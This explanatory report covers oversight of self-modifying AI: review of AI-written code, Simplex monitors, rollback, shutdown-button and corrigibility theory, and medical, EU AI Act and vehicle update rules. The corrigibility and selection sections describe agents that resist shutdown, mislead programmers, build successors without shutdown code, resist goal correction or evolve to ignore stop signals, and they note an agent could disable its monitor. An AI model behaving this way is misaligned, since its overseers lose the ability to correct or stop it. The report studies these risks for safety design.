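The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so the figures do not prove that reviewers became careless, but written criticism did not increase in line with the code. Before the surge, one in ten of the pull requests that received written comments took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That figure rose to 114 hours at its worst and was still about 73 in 2026. The company as a whole became faster again because fewer pull requests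 went through this queue, and towards the end of the study it began to approve some automatically.

When people read AI-written code, they may read it quite closely. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, allowing for size. The AI-written ones received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents studied also drew more comments on average than those from people, although they were merged sooner. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests produced jointly by people and AI in its open-source sample closed without any explicit review. These results are compatible if reviewers give more attention to each AI-written change they read but read a smaller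 share of the total.

Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on code with traces of AI use as they had written on code in early 2024. For code without such traces, the figure was 46 per cent. Comments therefore declined on more than just recognisably AI-written code, though the second group probably included some AI-written code that left no trace. The number of comments per thousand lines also falls if programs use more lines to do the same work.

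### Two readings of a flat revert rate

Less human review would matter little if the code remained just as good. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. After the researchers accounted for how busy developers were, they also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

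On a favourable reading, quality did not fall. Automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, and developers may have given AI the safer jobs. If serious faults had increased greatly, staff would probably have had to revert more changes within ten months of the announcement.

The other reading is that faults went unnoticed, because staff revert a change only after someone notices a fault in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of changes used to be faulty and staff soon noticed and reverted half of those, or 1 per cent of all changes. If the faulty share then doubled to 4 per cent and staff noticed only a quarter of those, they would still revert 1 per cent of all changes, but the faulty changes left in the software would have tripled from 1 to 3 per cent.

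At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had risen to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. He and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but do not rule out hidden problems. An audit could help decide between the two readings. Engineers would look for faults in a random sample of changes from before and after the surge, without knowing which period each change came from.

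### Handing control to a simpler program

When people cannot read every program in time, they can limit the effects an unread program can have. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture so that engineers could upgrade a machine's software while it was running. A complex controller, which does not have to be verified, normally runs the machine. A simpler controller, which engineers have verified, does the job less well or only brings the machine to a safe state. A monitor watches the machine and switches to the simple controller before the machine can cross a safety limit.

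For the warehouse robot, the complex controller could be a script that the robot wrote last night, and the simple one a short program that brakes in a straight line. Suppose the safety limit is the edge of a loading dock. At its top speed of 2 metres per second, the robot takes 3 metres to stop, as in the earlier braking example. If the monitor checks the robot's position every 0.2 seconds, the robot can travel 0.4 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the simple controller 3.4 metres from the edge. If the position sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the monitor has to switch at a reading of 3.5 metres.

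In general, the monitor can leave the complex controller in charge only while

$$\text{Reach}(x,\Delta)\subseteq R$$

Here $x$ is the present state of the machine, $\Delta$ is the time until the next check, and $\text{Reach}(x,\Delta)$ is every state that the machine could get into during that time, whatever the complex controller does. $R$ is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine within the limit. The monitor therefore has to know four things:

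- the state of the machine, and how wrong the sensors may be
- how far that state can change before the next check
- how long the switch takes
- the states from which the simple controller can recover.

The monitor does not depend on how the complex controller works, so the maker can replace that controller every night without repeating the proof, provided the physical facts behind the proof stay the same. A new script can change those facts, for example by making the robot carry heavier loads. If the robot then slows by only 0.8 metres per second each second instead of 1, its stopping distance grows from 3 to 3.5 metres, and a monitor still set for 3 metres may switch too late. The monitor therefore needs a weight sensor, or the maker has to assume the heaviest load the robot could carry.

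The wrapper that limits the robot's speed corrects individual commands, while Simplex replaces the controller that issues them. SEVerA's verified fallbacks do something similar for a language model's answers. A self-modifying agent could disable the monitor and the simple controller unless they have their own protected code and a direct connection to the brakes.

Simplex works best when engineers can measure the danger and know a safe state. A robot on a level floor can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its simple controller must be able to fly it. For an agent that answers customers or moves money, nobody has a formula for which situations are recoverable. The simple controller may then be a program that stops all actions and calls a person. This protects customers only if the monitor detects the problem before the agent sends the payment.

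### What rollback restores

After stopping a faulty system, people usually want to return to the last good version. If they have kept its code, they can restore that code exactly, but doing so does not undo the faulty version's effects on everything else.

| What the faulty version affected | Whether restoring the old code undoes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code and prompts | Yes, if somebody kept the earlier version | The previous route script runs again |
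| Stored data | Only with a suitable backup | The new version converted the stock list to a format that the old one cannot read |
| Memory | Only if people restore the memory too | The robot still has a note that says people always step aside |
| Messages and orders | No | A supplier has already sent 500 pallets |
| Physical effects | No | Boxes still block the fire exit |
| Copies elsewhere | No | A customer has installed the script on another maker's robots |

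If staff find the fault at three in the afternoon and restore the data from the midnight backup, they lose fifteen hours of records, including those of correct deliveries. They can instead keep the current data and repair the damaged entries, but then they have to work out which entries the faulty version wrote.

Memory is easy to overlook because it may look like ordinary data. The customer-service agent that learned to give refunds, for example, had changed its memory, so it could go on giving refunds if its operators restored last month's code but not its memory.

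If a company trains a model with faulty code and later restores the earlier version of the code, the model keeps what it learned. Bodkin and colleagues point out that correcting the model requires expensive retraining, and that the company may not detect the flaw.

Even the code is harder to restore when staff discover a fault late. In the example with 400 changes a day, going back to the version before change 2,500 also removes the 1,500 changes made after it, many of them useful. Staff could remove only the faulty change, but some later changes may depend on it, and the result would be a new program that nobody has tested.

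Makers can prepare for rollback by saving code, memory and data together, so that each version has a matching set. They can also delay actions that nobody can undo. If the warehouse system holds each supplier order for an hour, staff who notice a fault in that time can cancel it. Where a delay is impossible, as with a robot moving among people, the maker has to rely on limits that apply before the action.

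### Would a system keep its own off switch?

Stopping a system and restoring an old version both depend on the system not interfering. None of the experiments described so far found a self-modifying agent resisting shutdown for its own ends, but theorists have studied when a rational agent would resist.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. It lets its programmers change it or turn it off, and it does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. When it modifies itself or builds other agents, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and shut it down, so any agent it builds must also be corrigible.

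The paper concentrates on a shutdown button. The agent chooses an action, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent then chooses a second action. It prefers whatever gives the highest expected value of a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a number. The programmers want it to follow its normal goal $U_N$ unless they press the button, after which it should follow $U_S$, which rewards shutting down:

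$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S & \text{if somebody presses it}\end{cases}$$

Two theorems in the paper show that the size of the reward for shutting down matters. For example, an agent might expect 100 points from its normal work and a 50 per cent chance that somebody will press the shutdown button. It can change that chance to 10 or 90 per cent by interfering, for instance by misleading the programmers, but interfering takes 10 points off its normal work. The table gives the expected utility of each choice.

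| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely (10%) | Make a press likely (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **50** | **81** | 9 |
| 100 | **100** | 91 | 99 |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | **189** |

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 100 if nobody presses its shutdown button. If it gets 0 when someone presses the button, it does best by preventing a press. If it gets 200, it does best by causing one, perhaps by behaving so badly that the programmers want to stop it. If it gets 100 either way, it gains nothing by preventing or causing a press. Theorists call this utility indifference.

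Making an agent indifferent to shutdown does not ensure that its successors can be shut down. In some versions of the idea, the utility function includes a compensating term, which rises whenever the outcome after a press of the shutdown button becomes worse. *Utility indifference*, an entry on LessWrong, explains that an agent with one such formula behaves as if only its normal goal counted. Suppose that the shutdown code slows the agent slightly, which lowers its score by 1 point. If the agent deletes the code, the outcome after a press becomes 60 points worse, but the compensation rises by 60, so the agent still gains the 1 point. It therefore has a reason to build a successor without the code.

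Soares and colleagues also consider penalizing an agent for disabling its shutdown button or for building new agents that lack one. They object that the agent would still gain from avoiding shutdown, and so would have a reason to look for ways that the penalty does not cover. They would prefer an agent without that incentive, but knew of no utility function that met all their requirements. They acknowledge that it is easy to make a simple program stop at the press of a button. The difficulty begins when a system is capable enough to consider disabling the button or influencing the people who might press it.

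### When a rational agent changes its goals

An agent that can rewrite itself may also be able to rewrite its utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain would leave its utility function alone. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues compared three kinds of agent and showed that whether an agent would change its utility function depends on how it evaluates its future.

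| Agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Whether it foresees how a change will affect its later actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Not necessarily | It adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | No | It is indifferent to changes and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Yes | It keeps acting on its present goal |

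Suppose an agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at every step, and each later step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Its goal is to deliver boxes, and it expects an average of 0.6 a step. The total is

$$0.6\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=\frac{0.6}{1-0.9}=6$$

The agent could replace its goal with one that gives a utility of 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent would judge the future by the new goal, expect a total of 10 and make the change. A realistic agent would see that its later self would have no reason to deliver anything. Judged by its present goal, that future is worth perhaps 0, so it would keep the goal. An ignorant agent would expect to keep delivering whether or not it changed its goal, so it could make the change by accident.

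Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist attempts to change a goal that its designers specified wrongly, even though this kind of agent looks like the safest choice. For example, the programmers might realise that they should have told the agent to keep the fire exit clear. With the corrected goal, it would take longer routes and earn only 5.5 by its old measure, compared with 6 if its goal stayed the same, so it has a reason to avoid the correction.

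The same tendency would help if the original goal gave the right value to shutdown, because the agent would then have a reason to preserve that behaviour in every later version. But this depends on people getting the first goal right, and corrigibility is meant to protect them when they get it wrong.

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and knows what each change will do. Under their theorem, the agent could still make changes that leave its behaviour just as good by its original goal, such as adopting a faster way to calculate the same answers. It could also tamper with its sensors so that the goal only appears to be satisfied. The theorem applies only to agents that maximise an explicit utility function. The self-modifying agents in the experiments have no such function, so the theorem does not predict what they would do.

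### Selection without any wish to survive

A selection rule can favour versions that are hard to stop even if no version has a goal of avoiding shutdown. In an invented example, versions A and B of a delivery script each complete 80 per cent of their tasks when nobody interrupts them. In a test of 100 runs, staff send a stop signal during 20. Version A always stops. Version B checks for the signal less often and misses it half the time, so it continues through 10 of those runs and completes 8 of them.

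Version A completes 64 tasks and version B completes 72. If the selection rule counts completed tasks, it installs B, although B is no better at delivering boxes. Over many generations, the same rule could favour scripts that check for the signal less and less often.

Developers could leave every run with a stop signal out of the score. Both versions would then complete 64 of the remaining 80 tasks, and B would lose its advantage. This works well if the timing of the signals is unrelated to how a run is going. But if staff interrupt runs that are going badly, a script can benefit from being stopped. Suppose version C provokes staff into stopping 10 of the 16 runs it would otherwise have failed. It then completes 64 of the 70 runs that count, or 91 per cent. The agent with too large a reward for shutting down had the same incentive to get someone to press the button.

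Developers can avoid this by choosing the times of the stop signals at random before the test starts and counting any other interruption as a failure. But leaving the runs with planned stops out of the score only removes the advantage of ignoring the signal. A version that has lost its stopping code still scores as well as one that has kept it, and may win by luck or because it runs slightly faster. Developers therefore need a separate test that rejects any version that fails to stop, whatever its score. Like a protected case, this test must be out of the agent's reach. For a robot, developers can add a switch that cuts the power to the motors without going through the script.

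## Legal rules for systems that change after approval

The law determines whether a maker must repeat a safety test after each change and show anyone the result. Product laws usually require the maker to describe a product and provide evidence that a product fitting that description is safe before selling it. The approval covers the product as described, but after the software changes, the description may no longer match what customers are using. Requiring new approval for every change would leave known faults in use while makers waited for permission to fix them, but without any new approvals, the original one would eventually cover a product that no official had examined.

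A hypothetical alarm for hospital wards reads patients' heart rate, breathing and blood pressure, gives each patient a risk score between 0 and 1, and calls a nurse when the score reaches 0.70. After approval, the maker might lower that cut-off or replace the AI model, or the system might write itself a tool that reads the nurses' notes. Any of these changes could affect which patients get help in time.

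### Changes approved in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally has to file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan the FDA has already authorised. The agency's final guidance of August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), recommends that a plan for an AI device have three parts. The details for the ward alarm are invented.

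1. A description of the planned modifications. The cut-off may move between 0.60 and 0.80, and the maker may retrain the model on newer records from the same kinds of sensor.
2. The method for developing, validating and implementing them. Each new version must catch at least 90 per cent of the deteriorating patients in a reserved set of records, with no more than 120 false alarms per 1,000 patients. The maker does not release a version that fails.
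3. An assessment of their impact. The maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what they do in combination.

The combined effect matters because small losses add up. If the method allowed each version to catch one percentage point fewer patients than the version before it, ten updates could cut the share of patients the alarm catches from 92 to 82 per cent. Under the guidance, makers should therefore compare the modified device with the device as it was before any of the changes.

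The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. It accepts plans through all three main routes: 510(k) clearance for devices equivalent to one already on sale, De Novo classification for new kinds of devices with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices.

StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* explains that a plan is useful only for changes that would otherwise need a submission. Such changes still need FDA review if the plan doesn't cover them. The maker of the ward alarm can correct a spelling mistake on the screen without a plan. With the plan, it can also move the cut-off to 0.65. It needs a new submission to move the cut-off to 0.55, or to offer an alarm cleared for adults to children's wards. It also needs one if it moves the cut-off to 0.65 but skips the test on the reserved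 records, because the FDA authorised the method along with the change. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart for such decisions and covers the maker's labelling and quality control duties.

A plan can include automatic updates, which the software installs without a person approving each one. Under the guidance, the maker should identify these updates and state whether every device will get the same change or each will adapt to its own hospital. The plan should contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Nobody checks an automatic update before patients depend on it, so the tests in the plan have to catch any fault.

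Congress passed the exception into law, but the guidance is not legally binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". A maker may therefore propose a plan that departs from the guidance if it can persuade the FDA that the device will stay safe and effective.

### When a changed system counts as a new one

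The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products. Before selling such a system, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. Under Article 43(4), a system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines the term, and its logic fits on one line:

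$$\text{substantial}=\text{not foreseen}\ \wedge\ (\text{affects compliance}\ \vee\ \text{changes the intended purpose})$$

A change that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment is not substantial, even if it affects compliance. A provider who describes many possible changes at the start therefore has to repeat fewer assessments later. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels research organisation, calls this a strategic choice.

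Article 43(4) adds an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Under the recital, any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, requires a new assessment, whereas the definition covers only changes that do affect it. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but are not rules themselves, so it could be disputed whether a change that only might affect compliance requires a new assessment.

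When a changed product needs a new assessment, the Commission's general guide to product law does not require makers to repeat tests on aspects that the change has not affected, as CERRE explains. Whoever made the change must carry out the assessment. A hospital that substantially modified the ward alarm would legally become its provider and take on the provider's duties.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities. According to the Slovenian regulator's page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (AKOS), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to products under the safety laws in Annex I. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus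 Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, and counts medical devices among the Annex I products.

The amending regulation also clarified what a safety component is. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it only improves performance or convenience. A program that stops a warehouse robot for pedestrians therefore has a safety function. A route script that only speeds up deliveries does not, even though a bad one can send the robot into someone. The provider's stated purpose is a weak guide when the system writes its own scripts, because the provider stated it before the scripts existed.

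### Disputed cases under the AI Act

CERRE considers several changes to a system that ranks applicants for shop jobs. In one example, the personnel department retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. In another, the department uses the supplier's settings page to lower the score needed to reach the shortlist, which changes who gets interviews without changing any code or training data. In a third, the supplier replaces the system's general-purpose AI model with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. CERRE does not classify any of the three outright, because the classification depends on whether the change was foreseen in the first assessment.

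CERRE says that new functions that let a system use external tools and act more autonomously may affect its compliance. An agent with such tools might also start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. The Act makes a company responsible if it changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one, but CERRE considers this rule poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour.

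A permitted change to one system can also impair another that uses its output. In CERRE's hospital example, one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to set the alarm threshold afterwards. An update covered by an advance plan makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients. The second then receives scores unlike those in its validation tests and may work less well, even though it has not changed. Considered separately, neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. The first program's maker could test for this problem only if it knew which other programs used its scores.

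It is also unclear how the Act applies to systems that choose among variants while in use. Providers often give some users an updated version and compare the results. CERRE points out that such a trial could count either as development, which the Act partly exempts, or as deployment of a modified system. Article 60 allows supervised trials of high-risk systems in real conditions, with registration and the informed consent of participants. This process suits a trial lasting several months but is hard to apply to a program that tries another variant every few seconds.

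CERRE recommends that routine updates not count as substantial modifications, and suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to one. Its series of papers had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient rule, though CERRE states that the work is academically independent. The periodic check is still a good idea for self-modifying systems that have gone through many versions.

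A different test determines whether a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by modifying the model itself, such as the language model inside many agents. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) explain that, under the Commission's guidelines, the company is presumed to become the provider if the change uses at least a third of the computing power that trained the original. They warn that changes using less computing power can also alter a model's risks. The weight edits by Fan and colleagues, for example, needed very little. The threshold is only indicative, so a change below it can still make the company the provider if it significantly alters the model's capabilities or risks.

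### Approving the update process

Car makers update software too often for an authority to test every version, so vehicle law also regulates the update process. *UN Regulation No 156* (UNECE, 2021) requires manufacturers to have a software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, checking, recording and delivering updates. National authorities approve the procedures first and then each type of vehicle. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says in *Software updates* that it audits the management system and issues a certificate for up to three years, which it can withdraw early.

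For each update, the manufacturer records the purpose, the systems it may affect, and whether any of those have type approval, the official permission to sell vehicles of that type. It also has to confirm that the update has passed its tests and that the vehicle can install it safely. To find out whether the approval is affected, the manufacturer asks:

- whether entries in the documents behind the approval need to change
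- whether the old test results still cover the modified vehicle
- whether a changed function affects the approval.

If a change affects the approval, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. Asking whether test results from one version still apply to the next would be useful for any self-modifying system.

An inspector also needs to know which software a particular car has. The regulation uses an identifier called the RXSWIN, in which X stands for the number of another UN regulation. Steering software, for example, falls under Regulation 79, so its identifier begins with "RX79", according to the testing company UL Solutions. If the car does not store the identifier, the manufacturer must declare the software versions to the authority, and anyone with a standard reader must be able to read them from the car's diagnostic port. The identifier has to change when new software leads to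 an extended or new approval. It links a car to an approval but, unlike a hash of the installed program, does not identify the exact code, so two cars with the same RXSWIN may contain slightly different code.

Remote updates have additional rules. The manufacturer must be able to tell the user beforehand what the update is for, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable. If installing it while driving might be unsafe, the car must not be drivable until the update is finished. Zastrow (2021), in slides from the car maker Stellantis, adds that the car must have enough power to complete the update and be able to restore the previous version if the update fails. The regulation also accepts a car that goes into a safe state instead.

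According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, these rules have applied in the EU since July 2022 to new vehicle types whose makers use software to change approved characteristics after registration, and since July 2026 to new complete vehicles of that kind. The details are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, lists a German proposal from March 2026 that the same authority should issue both the certificate and the type approval, after enforcement suffered in a case where two authorities had divided the work. A proposal from May would let manufacturers get one approval for the software in cars already on the road and another for the software in new cars of the same type.

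These procedures require a version that the manufacturer can test before drivers receive it. If each car rewrote its own steering program, the manufacturer could not truthfully confirm that it had tested a program that did not exist yet. But the manufacturer could let the car choose among steering programs that had already been tested, because the procedures would cover each of them.

### A duty to send security updates

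The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 makes repair an obligation, not just a permitted change, for most products that connect to a device or network. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act excludes medical devices and cars that have their own EU rules, so it would cover the warehouse robot but not the ward alarm.

The maker must fix security holes without delay and distribute the fixes securely, normally free of charge. Where automatic security updates suit the product, they must be on by default, and the user must be able to postpone them or switch them off. The maker must support the product for at least five years, unless people are expected to use it for less time. Each security update must remain available until the support period ends, and for at least ten years after its release, which helps with machines that spend years in storage.

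Where technically feasible, the maker must also deliver security updates separately from new functions. Owners can then fix a vulnerability without accepting other changes. A self-modifying robot complicates this, because it may have rewritten the part that contains the vulnerability.

This Act has its own definition of substantial modification, which CERRE notes is close to the AI Act's. Under draft Commission guidance, the test is whether an update brings risks that the original assessment did not anticipate, for example by making a new kind of attack possible. An update that only fixes a vulnerability would not normally count as a substantial modification. If the robot wrote a tool that downloaded labels from suppliers' websites, the tool could give attackers a new way in, even though the robot's purpose had not changed.

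### The three changes compared

The table applies the American medical-device rules and the AI Act to the ward alarm. "Settled" means the answer follows from the text of a law, and "interpretation" means lawyers could reasonably disagree.

| Change | American medical-device rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The maker moves the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.65, within bounds stated and assessed beforehand | Settled: no new submission, if the FDA authorised the plan and the maker follows it | Settled: not a substantial modification, because the provider foresaw the change |
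| The system writes a tool that reads nurses' notes | Settled: a new submission, if the tool could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and no authorised plan covers it. Interpretation: whether a plan could cover a tool that nobody has seen | Interpretation: probably substantial, unless the first assessment covered such tools closely enough |
| The maker replaces the model | Settled: a new submission, if the new model could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and no plan covers it. Interpretation: how different a model one plan may allow | Interpretation: depends on whether the provider planned the replacement and assessed its effects |

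The answer for the cut-off depends on the stated bounds. If the maker had provided a slider from 0 to 1 without assessing what happened at each setting, the case would resemble CERRE's settings page. A hospital could argue that the maker foresaw any use of the slider. An authority could reply that providing a control is different from assessing it. The authority's reading seems better, because otherwise the exception would reward makers for adding controls they had never tested.

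How the AI Act's learning exception applies to the tool depends on the meaning of "functions". Calculating the same score faster adapts how the tool carries out an existing function, whereas reading notes gives the alarm a new source of information and perhaps new errors, such as treating a patient's old diagnosis as a present one. A provider could hardly have determined that change in advance unless it had at least named the notes as a possible source.

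The learning exception does not fit a replaced model well, because the maker installs the new model rather than the system learning it. The provider has to rely instead on the general rule for foreseen changes. If it has said only "We may upgrade the model", it has predicted the change but not assessed it. It would have a stronger case if it had committed to specific tests, pass marks and patient groups, as in an American plan. Both versions of the alarm would also remain subject to EU medical-device law, which has separate guidance on significant software changes.

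### Approving behaviour instead of code

The main argument for advance approval is speed. Suppose a new brand of blood-pressure cuff makes the alarm miss one additional patient a month in each of 200 hospitals. If an authority takes four months to review the correction, the alarm misses 800 more patients during the wait. If the plan covers retraining for new cuffs, the maker can run the agreed tests and send out the correction within days. Advance approval also gives makers a reason to decide on their tests before they know which result would suit them.

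The main argument against approving self-written tools in advance is that nobody can list programs that do not exist yet. When the FDA authorises an alarm cut-off between 0.60 and 0.80, the maker can test the alarm at many points in that range. The tools a system may write have no such range to test. An authority that approved all of them would be approving the program that writes them, without knowing what most of the tools would do.

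Supporters of advance approval can reply that a plan could set limits on behaviour that every version must stay within, instead of describing the code. The AI Act leaves some room for this, since its learning exception covers predetermined changes to a system's performance as well as to the system itself. The FDA leaves less room, at least for makers who follow its guidance, because it prefers a limited number of specific changes.

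Showing that a system meets an accuracy bound takes a lot of evidence. Suppose the maker must show with 95 per cent confidence that the ward alarm catches more than 90 per cent of deteriorating patients. If a new version actually catches 93 per cent, the maker needs records of about 560 deteriorating patients for an 80 per cent chance of passing. If one patient in twenty deteriorates, the maker needs records of roughly 11,000 patients in all. A maker can collect that many for a yearly update, but a system that proposes a version every night would have to reuse the same records, and some versions would eventually pass by luck.

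Accuracy bounds also miss anything that nobody measures. A tool that read nurses' notes could make the alarm more accurate while copying private details into its logs. Limits on what a tool may access, like those in L3M, are easier to enforce. A plan could reasonably allow the alarm to write tools that only rearrange the readings it already receives, as long as they have no network access and are newly tested for accuracy before use. A tool that reads the notes would still need a new submission, because the maker's earlier tests on heart rate, breathing and blood pressure don't show how the alarm handles text.
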